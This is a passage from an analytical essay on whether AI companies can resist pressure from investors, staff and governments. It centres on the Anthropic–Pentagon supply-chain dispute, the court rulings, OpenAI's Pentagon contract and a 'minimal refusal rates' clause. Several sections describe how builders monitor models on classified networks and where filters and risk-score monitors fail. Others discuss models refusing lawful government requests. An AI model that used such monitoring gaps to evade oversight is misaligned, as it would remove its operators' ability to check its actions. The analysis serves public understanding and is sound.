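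Investors could also leave the special share alone and attach a condition to their money. Suppose the company has enough cash for nine months, and an investor offers $20 billion if it will waive the restriction for one interior ministry. The trust's four directors can refuse, but if one of them votes with the shareholders' three, the waiver passes four to three. The trust can replace that director afterwards, but by then the company may have signed the contract.

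Four loyal directors can reject the money, but even they would find it hard to do so because the trust has none of its own to offer instead. If the company fails, a less careful buyer may acquire its model and staff, so the directors could sincerely decide that waiving one restriction does less harm. OpenAI's investors used this kind of leverage in 2024 and 2025 to insist on a restructuring, and they did not need a majority of the votes to do so.

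An investor could give managers a reason to drop the restriction without mentioning it, by promising money only if revenue reaches a level that the ministry's business would get them to. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo, though Anthropic blacked out the targets. Nothing suggests that the targets require any particular customer, but they do make it more expensive to turn a large one away.

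A company can best resist pressure from its funders when it has plenty of cash and several sources of more. Anthropic was in a good position before its listing, with $131 billion on hand, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash on hand. A few bad quarters could give its funders much more influence over it.

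Finally, suppose that nine in ten employees say they will join a competitor unless the board accepts the ministry's contract. The special share doesn't help, because its holder can elect directors but can't keep employees from leaving. Hart and Moore's theory suggests that staff will usually try to please whoever can lock them out of the weights and computers. But a competitor with its own weights and computers removes that threat, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. California, where many AI companies are based, also doesn't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

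The same threat could protect the restriction if the employees supported it. The trust's directors could then tell the investor that the money would buy a company without its researchers. The staff would then be protecting the restriction more than the special share was.

### What staff have won and lost

Employees have forced AI companies to change course at least twice, over Google's work on Maven and over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff opposed the dismissal. Only about 5 per cent of Google's employees protested against Maven, but they won because Google could drop it at little cost. Maven was reportedly worth as little as $9 million to Google at first, much less than the company might have lost if sought-after AI researchers had begun to leave.

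The employees' protest kept Google's technology out of the programme, which continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Google withdrew the pledge that came out of the protest less than seven years after making it, without giving the employees a vote.

Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The next month nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, again about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to give up military contracts, which they said conflicted with its mission statement and AI principles. Google kept the contracts.

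In 2026 some employees tried to prevent the classified agreement. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, by the former researcher Alex Turner, describes the attempt. Turner lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also drew up a framework for handling such deals, but nobody evaluated it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and then the company quietly signed. Hassabis maintained that Google's principles "haven't changed". This is one side's account, from someone who lost the argument, but the agreement itself isn't in dispute.

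A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). By October two researchers had left Google DeepMind, and EconoTimes noted a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave. These departures had not reversed the agreement by December.

Google had much more to lose by giving in to protesting employees than it had in 2018. It was competing with other large AI companies for military business, and the Pentagon had just shown what it might do to a supplier that refused. The protesters also lacked the advantages OpenAI's staff had in 2023, when a rich company offered to hire everyone and the investors wanted the same result as the staff. Employees who object to military work usually want something that costs the investors money.

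Staff can therefore influence a company, but not dependably, and they don't always favour restrictions. Employees with shares gain when the company grows, and some think it is right to help their country's armed forces. Each employee can also carry out a threat to resign only once, and those who leave Google over the Pentagon agreement can't sign the next staff letter.

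## Whether a builder can refuse a government

When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, the Pentagon was already removing Anthropic's Claude from its systems because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. That dispute, often seen as a test of whether an AI company can refuse a government, involves three powers that the law treats differently: a builder's power to decline a sale, the state's power to punish a builder that declines, and the state's power to force the builder to sell.

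### From the contract to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partner companies, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for ordinary ones. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those two prohibitions in force.

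The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials in a memo to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

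Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave both technical and principled reasons for refusing. He thought that Claude could not yet choose and attack targets reliably, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind, and that dropping the limits would contradict the company's founding values. A more reliable model would resolve only the technical objections. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

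Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected that Anthropic's limits were undemocratic and also worried about how they would work in practice. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military operations, but a commander might reasonably object to making even one such call.

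On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

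The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which, as worded, covered work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from all the department's systems within 180 days. The case for removal rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the capture of Venezuela's president. Yet on 4 March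 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the newer law.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
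| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Court and result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

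Under either law, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also requires officials to warn the supplier and consider its response before excluding it, unless the matter is urgent. Neither law mentions contract disputes. Congress passed the older law because it feared that foreign suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems.

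### The ruling in California

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and in August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the 2010 law covers hidden sabotage by an enemy, not a supplier that openly insists on its terms.

Lin also found that Michael had misunderstood the technology. According to evidence the government did not contest, Anthropic cannot alter Claude or shut it down once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and argued in public.

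The Pentagon had also skipped some required steps. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure, such as ending the contract.

Lin's most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without them. The government said Anthropic's refusal alone would have been enough. Lin disagreed, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and partly because the Pentagon's lawyers said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract would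 not have prevented the designation.

The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that statement was also the refusal, so the timing fits both explanations. The insults in Hegseth's announcement are stronger evidence. He complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", which have little to do with whether a supplier might tamper with its software.

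Lin's order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors therefore could not use Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported, even though Lin had just suspended the other designation.

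At the May hearing, judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao repeatedly raised the unpredictability of AI. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model has that problem, so it can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only one. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made an argument specific to Anthropic. She said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A customer that has built its systems around a model may indeed worry about what the supplier will forbid later.

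Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design so as to "deny" its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, the law covers a builder that trains its model to refuse certain tasks, however good its reasons. The majority wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". That passage is quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court.

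Anthropic argued that it has no switch for turning Claude off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't go on using old models "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder measure.

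The evidence for the risk was mixed. The judges relied on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The incident that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited before Lin involved users at the Centers for Disease Control who had the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. The two limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon. The majority's worry still has some basis, because Anthropic trains its models to follow principles it chooses, and nobody can list in advance everything such a model might refuse to do.

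The two courts do not contradict each other on the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law. But they disagree about speech. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on AI. The rulings differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which were broader and angrier in tone than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. However, Hegseth made both supply-chain findings on the same day, and both courts traced his reasons largely to Michael's memo.

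The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of the Chinese firm Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company without a proper hearing. In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the matter was urgent and said an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because Anthropic had since seen the evidence, responded and lost.

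### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third judge, thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding functions, so she read it as another kind of deliberate and deceptive attack. In her view, Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" rather than a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

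The wording partly supports each side. It helps the majority that Congress wrote "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and that somebody can extract data without malice. But the majority's definitions would cover a great deal of ordinary software. A company whose program stops working when the licence expires has designed its product to decline to allow its use. If that makes the company a potential supply-chain risk, the main limit on the law is the secretary's own judgement about national security, and the majority said courts owe that judgement deference.

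Henderson also said that if the company that replaces Anthropic objected to a use, it would have to give in or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any sign of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

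As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government had also appealed against Lin's first order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Until a higher court intervenes, Anthropic has defeated one designation but is still subject to the other.

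### Declining a sale and paying for it

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that a builder may refuse to sell. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful military uses of it. By this reasoning, Anthropic's mistake was to sell to the government while keeping that control.

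Simply ending the contract would have respected both sides' freedom, and Amodei had offered to help with that. The government's lawyers said this would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach the Pentagon inside other contractors' products. That is a real problem, but Michael's memo never mentioned it, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules seem to offer ways to deal with subcontractors.

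Whether the government may punish a refusal is less settled. Both courts agreed that it can't punish a company for campaigning for AI regulation. But a company that refuses a contract term will usually explain why, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the government say it acted because of the refusal, not the explanation. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may respond by keeping their disputes quiet. That would reduce the chance of the public debate that Gantt values.

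A builder that has never sold to the military is in a safer position than Anthropic was. The Pentagon can't complain that it depends on such a company, and an exclusion would take away business the company didn't want. But the company could still lose customers who also work for the Pentagon. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't require them to stop entirely, but a cautious contractor may find that simpler than proving which of its projects used Claude.

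### Whether the state can compel supply

Neither court had to rule on Hegseth's other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act. The Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president put orders for national defence ahead of a company's other work and require any company capable of filling such an order to accept it. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum fine is only $10,000. Individuals can go to prison for up to a year.

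Most uses of the Act are routine. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to hundreds of thousands of orders a year, generally with companies that are glad to have the business. In 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. In 2023 President Biden used a different part of it in an order requiring AI companies to report on their most powerful models, which Trump cancelled in 2025. In these cases the government wanted a product sooner or information about it, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply a product on terms it had refused.

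The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed the threat for the website Lawfare that February. He wrote that Hegseth might have been demanding either the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions or a new Claude, retrained to do things that the existing one refuses. The government has a better case for the first demand, though it isn't certain to win.

For the existing model, much depends on what Anthropic sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could say that its usage policy is one of its regular terms, and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could reply that terms of sale means things like price and delivery, and that removing two sentences from a contract doesn't make a different product. It could also rewrite the rules,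 since the Commerce Department issued them, not Congress.

The government would find it much harder to compel retraining. Anthropic would have to make something new, and it would argue that an order to change the model's principles forces it to speak, a claim that civil liberties groups had already made in its support. The Act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so even if the government could order Anthropic to accept the work, it could not use that power to stop a researcher from resigning.

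The best-known limit on the government's power to compel companies is a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War, the same war that produced the Defense Production Act. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Court held that he had no power to do so without Congress. The ruling is of limited help to Anthropic because Congress did pass the Defense Production Act, so the argument would be about how much power the Act gives the president.

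The remedies in Hegseth's two threats conflict. If the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would tamper with the next version of Claude, forcing the company to build that version against its will would increase the danger. Lin thought the threats were inconsistent for a different reason, which was that one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But a product can be both, because depending on a supplier is dangerous when the product is essential.

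A state can take delivery of a finished model, but it needs willing people to improve it, and this may be the builder's best protection against compulsion. The protection is weaker for weights that the customer already holds. Anthropic couldn't shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so the Pentagon needed the company's cooperation mainly for support and new versions.

Builders outside the United States may be less able to refuse their governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and a Chinese company could not expect to win in court against its defence ministry, as Anthropic partly did against the Pentagon.

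### What the refusal cost and what it achieved

Within hours of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform. The State Department and the Treasury also dropped Claude. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

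Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Nobody knows whether that estimate was right, because Lin suspended most of the measures after a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because most of the measures were suspended at the time. Still, Anthropic held a record share sale in November, two months after losing in Washington, so investors evidently did not think the remaining exclusion would ruin it. A smaller company with more of its business in defence might not have survived long enough to sue.

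Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he could choose from many other suppliers. OpenAI announced its deal within hours, and Google and others had followed by May.

Replacing Claude took much longer. The 180 days ran out in early September, but Toh and Mullins reported that the military was still struggling to remove it in October. An agency that changes models has to rebuild and retest every tool that relied on the old one.

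The government also wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the exclusion in court, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on the model. News reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. As with the execution drugs, a supplier had the most influence when its customer could not easily get the product elsewhere, but this wasn't enough to get Anthropic's exclusion lifted.

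Anthropic kept its promise, but no public evidence shows that its refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack. The refusal may have affected the terms other companies asked for, such as OpenAI's later wording on domestic surveillance and the two exceptions reported in Google's agreement. If the reports about Google are right, the Pentagon accepted terms from Google close to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Perhaps Google's exceptions are too weak to matter, or the Pentagon never much wanted the two uses and objected mainly to a supplier deciding what counted as either one.

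### Putting the answer in every contract

A government that expects refusals can make its terms a standard condition of sale. In March 2026 the GSA published a draft clause for AI suppliers that would let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. It would also bar those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause goes further than Hegseth's memo because it applies to civilian agencies and covers refusals trained into the model as well as contract terms.

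A clause like this would be easier to defend in court than the designation, because the government would be stating what it wants to buy, and a builder that disliked the terms could decline without anyone calling it a threat to national security. The clause could also be more effective, because a builder that rejected a standard GSA clause might give up most of its federal customers at once, whereas Anthropic negotiated over one department's business. Small companies would probably sign. The largest builders would have some power to resist, but only if several refused together, since the GSA could do without one supplier more easily than without all the best models.

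The draft clause would also be hard to comply with. A builder can easily delete a usage policy, but it can't guarantee that a model will never refuse a lawful request, because models sometimes refuse by mistake. The line between a safety limit and a discretionary policy is also unclear. If a model won't help to design a virus, the GSA would have to decide whether the refusal comes from the builder's policy or from the way the model was built. A supplier could be in breach over behaviour that it never intended.

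Congress could narrow what "any lawful use" clauses permit by outlawing specific uses. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a law that would stop the Pentagon from using AI to kill without human authorisation, carry out mass surveillance of Americans or launch nuclear weapons. She hoped to add it to the annual defence bill. If Congress adopted those limits, the clauses would exclude these uses without being rewritten. Every supplier would then have the restrictions that Anthropic wanted without having to risk its business by asking for them.

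## Whether a builder can see and stop what a customer does

If Congress passed Slotkin's limits, someone would still have to detect any violations by the Pentagon. Builders have the same problem with their own restrictions. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months about two prohibited uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to check whether the military was already using Claude for either.

### Four places a model can run

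A builder can see the most of what customers do on its own service, where it can keep records and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the companies that were copying Claude. Even there, outsiders sometimes give the warning. Techdirt reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of export controls imposed after Amazon, one of its biggest investors, warned about a jailbreak.

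When another company sells the model from its own cloud, that company's rules may replace the builder's. OpenAI's terms banned military use in 2023, but the Pentagon could access OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had licensed the technology and offered it on Azure under different policies. TechRadar attributes this account to several OpenAI employees.

When a customer uses a model through a contractor's product, the contractor stands between the customer and the builder. A Pentagon analyst who uses Claude inside a contractor's software never deals with Anthropic. The contractor agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but the analyst may never have read it. If the builder hosts the model, it may see the contractor's requests without knowing who made them.

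On a classified network, a builder may not be able to see anything a customer does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has filters that detect harmful requests and sometimes block them, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

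| Where the model runs | What the builder can see | What the builder can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own service | Requests and answers, if it keeps them | Any request or account |
| Another company's cloud | Whatever the two companies agreed, sometimes only total usage | Often nothing without the cloud company's help |
| A contractor's product | At most the contractor's requests | The contractor's access, if the builder hosts the model |
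| A classified network, as with Claude Gov | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Nothing already delivered, only later versions |

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI believes it has found a way to monitor how its technology is used on a classified network. On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, OpenAI published parts of its own deal with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines that bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

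The contract language begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. The sentences that follow narrow that permission.

OpenAI's system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause cites a Pentagon directive from January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and has senior officials review many new autonomous weapons, but doesn't ban such weapons. If the officials approved one that could attack without a further human decision, the clause would probably not stop OpenAI's system from directing it.

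The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. It covers only decisions that the same laws and policies already require a human to approve. The ministry's loyalty scores sound very much like "social credit", but the clause would not forbid them if no rule required a person to approve each score.

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on these clauses. It supplies the model only through the cloud and does not install it on drones or other equipment in the field. It argues that fully autonomous weapons can't use the model because they would need one on board. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one about software that runs in a data centre, chooses targets and sends them to weapons elsewhere.

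OpenAI also runs its own filters, which it can update, and expects them to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic had nothing like this on Claude Gov. But a filter processes text, and the red lines mostly concern the user's purpose. A request to match phone locations with names may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. A filter also can't determine whether a person will check a list of targets before somebody fires. OpenAI hasn't explained who receives an alert from a classified system, or what they are allowed to do about it.

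OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to work alongside the Pentagon, and they might fill some of the gaps, since they could learn things that no filter would catch. But they could not tell the press or colleagues without a clearance, who may include the people who decide whether to end the contract. Sam Altman also told OpenAI's employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed.

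OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". Tillipman's account of federal buying suggests this may be harder than it sounds, since a supplier must usually keep working during a dispute. The rules could be different here because OpenAI's work for the Pentagon began as a prototype deal rather than an ordinary purchase. The company has not published a termination clause.

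OpenAI says the agreement includes terms on the cloud, the filters and the cleared staff, but it hasn't published those clauses. The contract language it released covers only permitted and forbidden uses. The Intercept (2026) complained in March that the company had released only snippets, so nobody outside it could verify its claims.

### Whether the red lines only restate the law

Many critics thought OpenAI had promised very little. In *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*, Field (2026) disputed Altman's account of what the law forbids. In another journalist's article, excerpted in *Briefly*, several legal experts said the Pentagon could probably use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance without breaking the law.

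The critics were mostly right about the February text, which largely repeats existing law. It requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and intelligence laws and an executive order, all of which already bind the Pentagon. It bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so the ban presumably doesn't cover monitoring that those authorities allow. It also bars the system's use in domestic policing except where the law lets the military take part. Repeating the law in a contract still has some value, because it may give OpenAI its own reason to stop if the Pentagon breaks that law.

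On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that went further. The Pentagon agreed that the ban on intentional domestic surveillance covers deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data it has bought. No statute forbids such tracking, as the ACLU and CDT had pointed out, so the contract now seems to prohibit something legal. Tillipman's doubts about "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" still apply. But the Pentagon would struggle to argue that the amendment allows it to buy Americans' location data to follow them.

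According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit presumably also applies to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which was buying Americans' location data in 2021. The two sides could remove the limit by signing another contract, which the public might never see.

OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. The wording supports this best for the 2023 weapons directive, which the contract cites by date. Elsewhere the contract refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, which lawyers would normally read as whatever is in force when somebody uses the system. If Congress expanded surveillance powers, the Pentagon could argue that the contract let it use the system under those new powers.

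The critics' claim fits the clauses on weapons and high-stakes decisions much better than it fits the clause on purchased data. The purchased-data clause adds the most to existing law, but it may also be the hardest to enforce, because a file of phone locations doesn't show who paid for it.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

More of the contracts came out in September 2026, when The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of records through a freedom of information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The government had blacked out much of the text.

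Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI and war, told Biddle that the terms had engineers "working in lockstep" with the military on surveillance and targeting. All four agreements also contained a clause on sharing information in both directions. A builder may learn a lot about military plans from its own engineers, even if it can't read any prompts. But it could know what a customer plans to do with a prototype and still not know what thousands of users did with the finished system.

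An updated contract numbered P00003 calls for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that turns down the military's requests as seldom as possible. A separate form that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day, three weeks before it announced its deal for classified networks.

OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the document was an early Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time, as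 Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later said the phrase was not in any active contract with OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026). His statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial because it doesn't rule out that the phrase was in an earlier contract that the two sides have since replaced. Both accounts could also be true if there were two versions of P00003 and the government released the wrong one, but the public record doesn't settle the question.

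Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, which would have committed OpenAI to refusing as little as possible. An army has an innocent reason to want this, because it can't do much with a model that refuses ordinary questions about weapons. But the clause would also have made OpenAI's filters harder to use, because every blocked request would count against that commitment, even when the filter had correctly caught someone crossing a red line.

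### The Venezuela inquiry

Anthropic could not consult any filters on the Pentagon's systems, so it had to rely on what people told it. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports said the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, and that an Anthropic executive had afterwards asked Palantir about it. Anthropic told reporters that its conversations with partners had covered only routine technical matters.

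The court record confirms less than news reports claimed. Emil Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use during an operation. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

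It isn't clear whether the two sides disagreed about the contract. Michael's memo described the use as clearly permitted. But the appeals court referred to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Asking a contractor was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out how the military was using its model. Michael then cited the question as a sign of the company's hostility. Other builders may conclude it is safer not to ask, but then they can't monitor or enforce their restrictions.

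### Claude and the Minab strike

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly still ran Claude, because the order had given the Pentagon six months to remove it.

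Nobody has established publicly that Claude played any part in choosing the school. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

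Amodei's answer fits what Anthropic had told the courts about its access. It also shows that a builder may know little about how its AI was used, even after a disaster. Anthropic would need the Pentagon or Palantir to tell it what Claude had done, and both have reasons to withhold that information.

If a person approved the strike, it probably broke neither of Anthropic's restrictions, because the company had objected only to *fully* autonomous weapons. But the effect of that restriction depends on how carefully the person checks. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many officers can work at once, so the pace doesn't prove that they approved targets without looking. Anthropic couldn't have settled this even by reading every prompt, because a prompt doesn't record how long someone considered a target before approving it.

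### Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel

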